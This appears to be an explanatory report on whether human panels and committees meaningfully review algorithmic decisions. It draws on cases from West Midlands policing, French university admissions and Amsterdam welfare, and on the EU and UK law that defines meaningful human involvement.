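| Model flagged them | 41 | 66 | 107 |
| Model did not flag them | 13 | 880 | 893 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

A model that flagged nobody would have been right about 946 people in 1,000, more than this one was. The committee could therefore learn very little from the headline accuracy, and the 38 percent figure mattered much more to anyone an offender manager might visit.

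That figure had fallen since the first tests. The Lab found the fall hard to interpret because so few people had moved into the high-harm group. Oswald and colleagues point out that the minutes from November 2022 onwards contain no comment from the committee on the fall, although avoiding false alarms was one of the things members had praised in 2019. Members had asked good questions about the model's inputs but seem to have missed this warning in its outputs. An early version of another rebuild in 2022 did much better on this measure.

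### Whether suspicion should count

In 2019, members welcomed the model's exclusion of people who had only ever been suspects. Offender managers came to see this as a defect, complaining that a prolific offender's harm score ignored crimes still under investigation (West Midlands Police, 2023).

In November 2022 the Lab proposed adding suspect data to the score, including for people with no history of offending. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2023) describe the committee as "uneasy". One member thought the change would alter the nature of offender management, and another said it could be justified if the police offered suspects help instead of simply arresting them. The committee asked for a clearer definition of a suspect.

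The committee discussed the proposal again three months later. A member suggested that much of the new data could be "noisy", and the presenter replied that it would affect only the harm score, not the predictive model. The committee asked for a case study that also considered the downsides, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Data Ethics Committee* (2023) minutes.

West Midlands Police (2024) later repeated that the predictive model used only data on charged offenders. But the model predicts who will count as high-harm, and in the 2019 design the harm score determined that. Data on suspects would therefore stay out of the predictions only if the Lab kept a separate score, based on charges alone, to define high-harm.

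The Lab presented its two case studies to the committee in June 2024. In both, including suspect data raised the score earlier, which might have prompted staff to intervene sooner. But two cases in which suspicion proved useful cannot show how many suspects would score highly and never commit a serious crime. When a member asked how often the extra data would have led to much earlier identification, the Lab said this was difficult to answer because each case took so much work.

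The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2024) minutes then describe the sharpest disagreement over an input in these records. Several members objected that the tool could now include people the police had never charged, which they saw as contrary to the presumption of innocence. They also feared that the change would deepen existing inequalities. Others replied that ignoring suspicions could leave people in danger, especially in domestic abuse cases, where victims often withdraw their support for a prosecution. One member argued that recent case law might oblige the force to use the data it held. The chair pointed out that offender managers had asked for the change.

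Two members, Anindya Banerjee and Claire Paterson-Young, had the minutes record that they could not approve the project. The committee suggested a safeguard so that nobody could enter offender management on suspicion alone. It asked the Lab to return with a design for the safeguard and again withheld its approval until it had more information.

In reply to a freedom of information request, West Midlands Police later listed four predictive models it was using in 2025. The offender model was not among them, and the reply gives no reason. The committee's doubts may have contributed, but so may the false alarms or offender managers hardly using the predictions, as the Lab's own evaluation had found.

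### How much influence the committee had

Oswald, the evaluation's lead author, has chaired the committee since it began, and co-author Paterson-Young is a member, so the evaluation was not independent, although six other researchers also worked on it. The team interviewed 10 committee members, 6 people from the Lab and the police, and 10 community representatives, who were recruited partly through the commissioner's office. People who valued the committee may have been more willing to take part.

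Several interviewees credited the committee with stopping projects. The best example is a national model for predicting who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The police presented its predictions as 54 percent accurate, and members repeatedly replied that this was not good enough. The developers then found a mistake in the code, and the true accuracy was much lower. An interviewee from the Lab or police said the project ended "partly" because of the committee.

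The Lab also dropped some ideas on its own. In July 2020 it told members that it would not build a model to predict violence from reports of community tension because the predictions would not be accurate enough to be useful. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) minutes show that members praised the decision but did not need to give any advice. Counting abandoned projects would therefore exaggerate what the committee achieved.

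Some of the committee's influence was less visible. One interviewee described warning colleagues that they would not want to defend a particular idea in front of it. Another complained that finished tools went unused because people thought the committee had to approve them, when the decision belonged to the chief constable.

The process also had serious gaps. No public document systematically recorded which recommendations the force had followed. The committee had no clear procedure for bringing a project back for review after launch, and members often did not know what officers would do with a prediction. Technical language made it harder for community representatives to take part. Oswald and colleagues found that the minutes explicitly mentioned the right to a fair trial only once, although the committee had reviewed several models that predicted people's future crimes. One member hoped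 the work was more than "tick-box compliance" but could not tell.

Minutes and interviews also cannot show whether the Lab would have removed the fruitless searches without a committee. They do not show whether removing those searches made the force treat any group more fairly, because nobody published error rates by ethnicity before and after the change. Comparing similar forces with and without a committee would be more informative, but this committee was the first of its kind in British policing.

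The committee is now called the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. Oswald still chaired it in March 2025, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Panel* (2025) minutes. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* says that members' concerns led the force to change an AI chatbot that answers non-emergency calls. The force made clear to callers that they were not talking to a person and gave them a way to reach one.

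The annual report also covers a model that predicts serious harm by or against people involved in stalking cases. Members worried about false alarms and missed cases, and asked the force to bring the model back after further development. The force's list of models in use in 2025 includes one for this purpose. Neither document shows whether the panel saw the model again before the force began using it.

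### French committees that set the weights

Since 2018, most applicants to higher education in France have used a national platform called Parcoursup. Each programme has a committee that chooses its criteria, decides how much each should count and ranks the applicants, so the people who question the inputs can also change them. Many committees start with a provisional ranking calculated by a local software tool, and members can then read the files and change the order. These committees therefore do both model review and case review.

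The choice of weights can decide who gets a place. Suppose one applicant has 16 out of 20 in mathematics and 10 in French, and another has 12 and 15. If mathematics counts for 70 percent and French for 30, the first applicant wins by 14.2 to 12.9. If mathematics counts for only 40 percent, the second wins by 13.8 to 12.4.

The 2018 law that introduced this system lets applicants ask for the criteria used to assess them and the academic reasons for the decision, but it keeps the committee's deliberations secret. A students' union, UNEF, challenged these limits. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council, which rules on whether French laws comply with the constitution, upheld the law on the condition that every institution publish, after each admissions round, the criteria it used and how far it relied on an algorithm. Institutions do not have to publish the algorithm itself, so an outsider may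 learn that a programme considered mathematics marks without learning how much they counted.

In a report published that February, the national audit office, the Cour des comptes, had found that programmes with many more applicants than places relied heavily on automatic ranking. This saves a great deal of reading, since at five minutes per file, one person would need about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work, to read 4,000 applications. The auditors recommended that these programmes publish their local algorithms. They also objected to committees considering which school an applicant had attended, an input that can favour pupils from prestigious schools whatever their own ability.

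These committees had legal control over the formula but lacked the time to read the files. Where members only adjusted a few names near the cut-off, they deliberated mainly when choosing the weights, the part of the process that applicants could see least clearly.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, 2025) describes how Amsterdam consulted people its model might score. The model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications for investigation if they might contain errors or fraud. The city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates.

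Council members asked whether the city needed such a system and how it would prevent discrimination. They opposed it, but the city went ahead with a pilot.

The developers had tried to choose inputs that would not lead to discrimination. They used 15, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of past addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. But in tests, a model trained on about 3,400 past investigations still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. To correct for this, the developers gave some of the past cases more weight in training, which reduced the gap in their tests.

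In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women too often. It also picked out more people for investigation than the existing process did, without being clearly better at finding the right ones. The city abandoned the project that November.

The results supported the council's fear of discrimination, though not in the form many people would have expected. They also show a limit of reviewing only the list of inputs. A panel could have approved all 15 inputs, and even the corrected model, without being able to foresee how the model would behave with new applicants.

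The city stopped Smart Check because of the pilot, not because the council objected. The council had opposed scoring applicants at all, while the city was concerned with whether the model worked. If the pilot had gone well, the city could have adopted Smart Check over the council's objections.

### Advice without power

Critics argue that advisory panels can make a project look accountable while leaving the agency free to do what it likes. The West Midlands committee has no budget or powers of its own, and it depends on the commissioner's office for its secretariat. In June 2024 the chief executive of that office said the region had faced few concerns about police use of data and AI because of the committee's work. That could mean the committee had prevented bad projects, or that it had made the public less inclined to ask questions.

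Defenders of the committee say it has influence in practice. Gibbons interviewed one of its creators about the "teeth" it has despite being only advisory, in *National police data ethics committee could help build public trust in AI*. The removal of the stop-and-search data and the end of the serious violence project support this view. The committee publishes most of its papers, so outsiders can see what it objected to, and a chief constable who ignored a clear warning would have to explain why if the project later went wrong.

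That defence works only if people can find out what the force did next. The committee asked for more information on the offender model in at least five meetings over five years. These requests kept the project under scrutiny, but they never amounted to a refusal that the chief constable would have had to accept or publicly overrule. Oswald and colleagues recommend that the force and commissioner record how each piece of advice affected a project, and publish the record where appropriate. This would take little effort and make it much harder for a force to take credit for having a committee while ignoring its advice.

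## Legal and practical tests of meaningful review

An advisory committee has influence only while the agency chooses to listen to it. European and British law give people more protection when a computer makes an important decision about them, but much of that protection no longer applies if a person takes a real part in the decision. Agencies therefore have an incentive to claim that a panel decides, and courts and regulators have had to work out when that claim is true. Their tests do not bind the American child protection teams, but anyone can use them to judge such a team.

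### When a person only signs

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the former UK version, which used nearly the same words.

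As regulators read "solely", an agency cannot escape the rule by paying someone to click "approve". In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summed up the British and European guidance. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they must not apply it routinely. They should consider all the available input data and other factors. When someone challenges an automated decision, European guidelines quoted by the ICO call for a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything the person adds. A panel that saw only a score would fail this test, no matter how long it discussed the case.

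In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a fine that followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed some permanently when the ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. The Dutch regulator found that these decisions were fully automated, so the case does little to clarify how much a human reviewer has to do.

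### When one organisation scores and another decides

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a bank's reliance on a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

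The court reasoned that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because SCHUFA could refer them to the bank, and the bank could not explain a score whose workings it did not know.

The court did not set a numerical threshold for "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether a panel relied on the score, because a panel that reads the same history as the model will often agree with it. Suppose 100 applicants have scores that fall in the range for refusal, and the panel refuses 95 of them. If the panel would have refused 90 without the score, the score added 5 refusals, but if it would have refused 50, the score added 45. An agency could find out which is true by hiding the score in a random share of cases, as the large Colorado county did.

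In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be.

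For the second child in the toy example, the log-odds formula would fail this test. Explaining that the predicted risk would have been 5 percent instead of 10 without the earlier foster placement would come much closer to passing. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interest in secrecy against the interest in an explanation. A secrecy agreement like the one that hides which inputs the Colorado model retained could not simply override a request for an explanation.

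However, this right applies to automated decisions. If a panel actually decides a person's case, that person may have a weaker claim to an explanation of the score than someone rejected by a computer. Another law may still require an explanation, as French rules partly do for university admissions.

### The British test

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the country's version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations can now make most such decisions, but they must tell the people affected, hear their objections, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

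The Act is less strict with some agencies. A police force can skip the safeguards, for example to avoid harming a criminal investigation, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Even if that person never used the opportunity, the process would apparently meet this test, though not the ordinary one.

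The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can do so by regulation. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, gives five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
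- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how they were involved. Spot checks are not enough because they leave the other cases with no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either, because designers act long before anyone decides a particular case.

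Under this guidance, reviewing the model rather than individual cases cannot make a decision "human", however carefully panel members choose the inputs. If a French admissions committee worked under the British rules, setting the weights would not count as human review, and rereading a few files near the cut-off would count only for those applicants.

The ICO found the same unevenness among employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most of them believed their managers made the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study of a manager who can see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager reads the green candidates' answers but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. A panel can therefore make both solely automated decisions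 and decisions with meaningful human involvement in the same meeting.

Organisations' own descriptions of their oversight are a poor guide to whether review is meaningful. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI reported checking its outputs and only 2 percent reported no oversight, but it also found that oversight varied widely.

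The guidance is a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the final text will inform a statutory code of practice (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

### A duty to ask whether the score is any good

The British safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply once a panel is meaningfully involved. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an older rule should still protect people: public authorities must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. This duty comes from the *Tameside* case, in which an education secretary ordered a council to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools because he doubted it could select pupils for them in time. He had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without its teachers' help.

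Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation should examine the system's suitability and reliability, as well as the facts of the case. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns in *AI in local decision making* that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from or why they are relevant. An offender manager who relied on an input called "topic5_max_value" would be in that position.

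The duty to inquire is limited because authorities can largely decide how much to inquire. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig wants a more demanding standard for AI. Huq thinks the existing standard can be adapted to AI, because information about a system's reliability matters more as authorities rely on the system more.

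### The AI Act and the two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that decide on university admission or public benefits. Developers must build each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override that output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

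The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

If each checker misses 10 percent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 percent of them. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake, which would leave the figure closer to 10 percent. The rule also requires separate checks rather than a discussion, so it is more like the private ratings some panels make before they talk than like a panel discussion.

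None of this applies yet. A July 2026 law, covered in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), changed the timetable. Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Law | Applies in December 2026 | Requires a panel | Requires someone to examine inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
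| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | No | Not in the text, but guidance expects reviewers to consider the data |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes | No | Not in the text, but draft guidance expects reviewers to consider the data and factors used |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | No, though two people must check some biometric matches | No, though Article 10 requires developers to examine training data for bias |

No provision in the table gives a panel the power to strike out an input it thinks unfair.

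### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a suitable person with enough authority will catch a bad score. Ben Green disputed that in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He argued that people generally cannot do what the policies require. People defer to wrong outputs, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision less accurate or more biased.

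Green also thinks such rules do harm. They reassure the public, so agencies can adopt tools that would otherwise look too risky. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame a caseworker who had little chance of preventing it.

He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

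The evidence since then partly supports Green. European professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, as he would predict. Allegheny County's screeners fit his view less well, since they compensated for many scores that were too low, but they could consult the original records. His objection is strongest where reviewers have nothing to check a score against.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the criticism. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They propose dividing the work into layers. Some people check individual outputs as they appear, others study results over weeks and can retrain or redesign the system, and a third group enforces rules and contracts. A panel that sees one family at a time cannot tell whether a model is unfair to a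 whole group, but the people who study results over weeks might.

They also hold that oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is close to Green's standard. But they offer a framework and a template, and do not test whether layered oversight meets that standard.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can weaken) and the motivation to do the job properly. In workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted clearer roles, more insight into the AI's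 reasoning and a chance to talk to other overseers. That last preference mildly supports using panels, but it isn't evidence that panels make overseers more accurate.

The newer work describes the conditions for good oversight better than the policies Green criticized, but an agency still has to test whether its own version works. The large Colorado county came close to what Green wants when it ran a randomized trial before giving every team the score, though every family in the trial had a panel.

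### Conditions an auditor can check

"Meaningful" is hard to audit, but its parts are easier. The table draws on the legal tests and on the evidence about panels.

| Condition | What an auditor would look for | A result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the inputs and their meaning | A plain list of inputs beside the score, and members who can name what the model leaves out | Douglas County staff blamed scores on criminal records that the model did not use |
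| Information the model lacks | Overrides that name a relevant fact missing from the list of inputs | Colorado teams with a score seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores |
| Time | The spread of minutes per case, not only the average | French programmes with far more applicants than places relied heavily on automatic ranking |
| Power to depart from the score | No penalty for overriding, and real overrides in both directions | Allegheny supervisors closed at least a fifth of cases with a "mandatory" flag |
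| Independence | Private ratings that members filed before the discussion | People who thought they knew their colleagues' preferences paid less attention to new facts |
| Recorded reasons | Reasons written at the time, including reasons for following the score | Without a public record of the response to its advice, the West Midlands committee's influence is hard to trace |
| Monitoring of overrides by group | Override rates and later outcomes for each group | Allegheny staff had a racial gap of 9 points, against 20 in a simulation of the tool alone |

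A panel can pass several of these tests with paperwork alone, without changing what it does, so an auditor should also test the panel directly. For example, the auditor can add a few practice cases to the agenda, each with a correct file and a wrong score. Some scores should be too high and some too low, because Allegheny's screeners were much better at catching scores that were too low. If members catch neither kind of error, access to the inputs is not helping them much.

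An average review time can hide very short reviews. If a panel spends 1 minute on each of 40 cases and 20 minutes on each of 60 others, its average is 12.4 minutes, about the same as Douglas County's. Some of the 40 cases may have been obvious. But if nearly all of them had low scores, the panel may be treating them as the recruiting manager treated the red candidates.

To keep panel members' judgments independent, an auditor should insist that they keep their first ratings private from one another. The auditor should leave open when members see the model's score, since the evidence on timing is mixed.

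Guidance from ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, advises organisations to track how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI's output, and to flag reviewers who routinely agree with it. An auditor should also compare those rates between groups.

Suppose a panel reviews 300 high-scoring reports, 200 about families in group A and 100 about families in group B, and closes 75 of them, or 25 percent. If 60 of the closed reports concern group A and 15 concern group B, the closure rates are 30 and 15 percent, a gap that the overall figure doesn't show. The gap could reflect bias, or the allegations against group B could have been more serious. The auditor would need to compare similar allegations and look at what later happened to the children.

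Small agencies will have trouble with this check. If group B had only 20 high-scoring reports and the panel's true rate of closing them was 25 percent, the observed rate would often be off by 10 points in either direction by chance alone. The agency would have to combine several years of records or pool its records with those of neighbouring agencies.

### Who answers for a group's decision

If all five members of a panel agree, each can truthfully say that the outcome would have been the same without their vote. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. A model's score adds to the problem because members can blame the model's developers, and the developers can reply that the panel was free to disagree.

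Huq notes that a public authority keeps legal responsibility for a decision that AI only assisted, so a parent doesn't have to work out which member of a panel was at fault. That responsibility may extend to mistakes made by the system's developer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that British law leaves developers too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to spot the risks.

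It is still unclear who inside the agency should have noticed a problem. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight has to be somebody's explicit job. In a screening team, the person who reads out the family's history could be responsible for its completeness, and the supervisor for the decision and how the team reached it. Someone outside the team should be responsible for the accuracy of the inputs, and a senior official for the choice to use the model at all. In Allegheny County, a named person responsible for checking the inputs and investigating odd scores might have found the database fault sooner.

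Written reasons connect reviewers to a particular decision. A useful record would state the decisive facts, who supplied each one, what the score was and whether it changed anyone's mind. It would also name anyone who disagreed, as the West Midlands minutes did when two members could not approve the use of suspect data. A panel can still invent reasons for a choice it has already made. But if it attributes a high score to a father's conviction that was not one of the model's inputs, anyone with the list of inputs can see the error.

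Naming one person as responsible creates risks. A supervisor who expects to take all the blame for a child's death may send an investigator to every family, or follow every high score because that is easier to defend. She may also dominate the discussion, which would defeat the purpose of having a panel. An agency can reduce these risks by asking her to speak last and by judging her on whether the team read the records, heard objections and gave honest reasons, all of which she can control.
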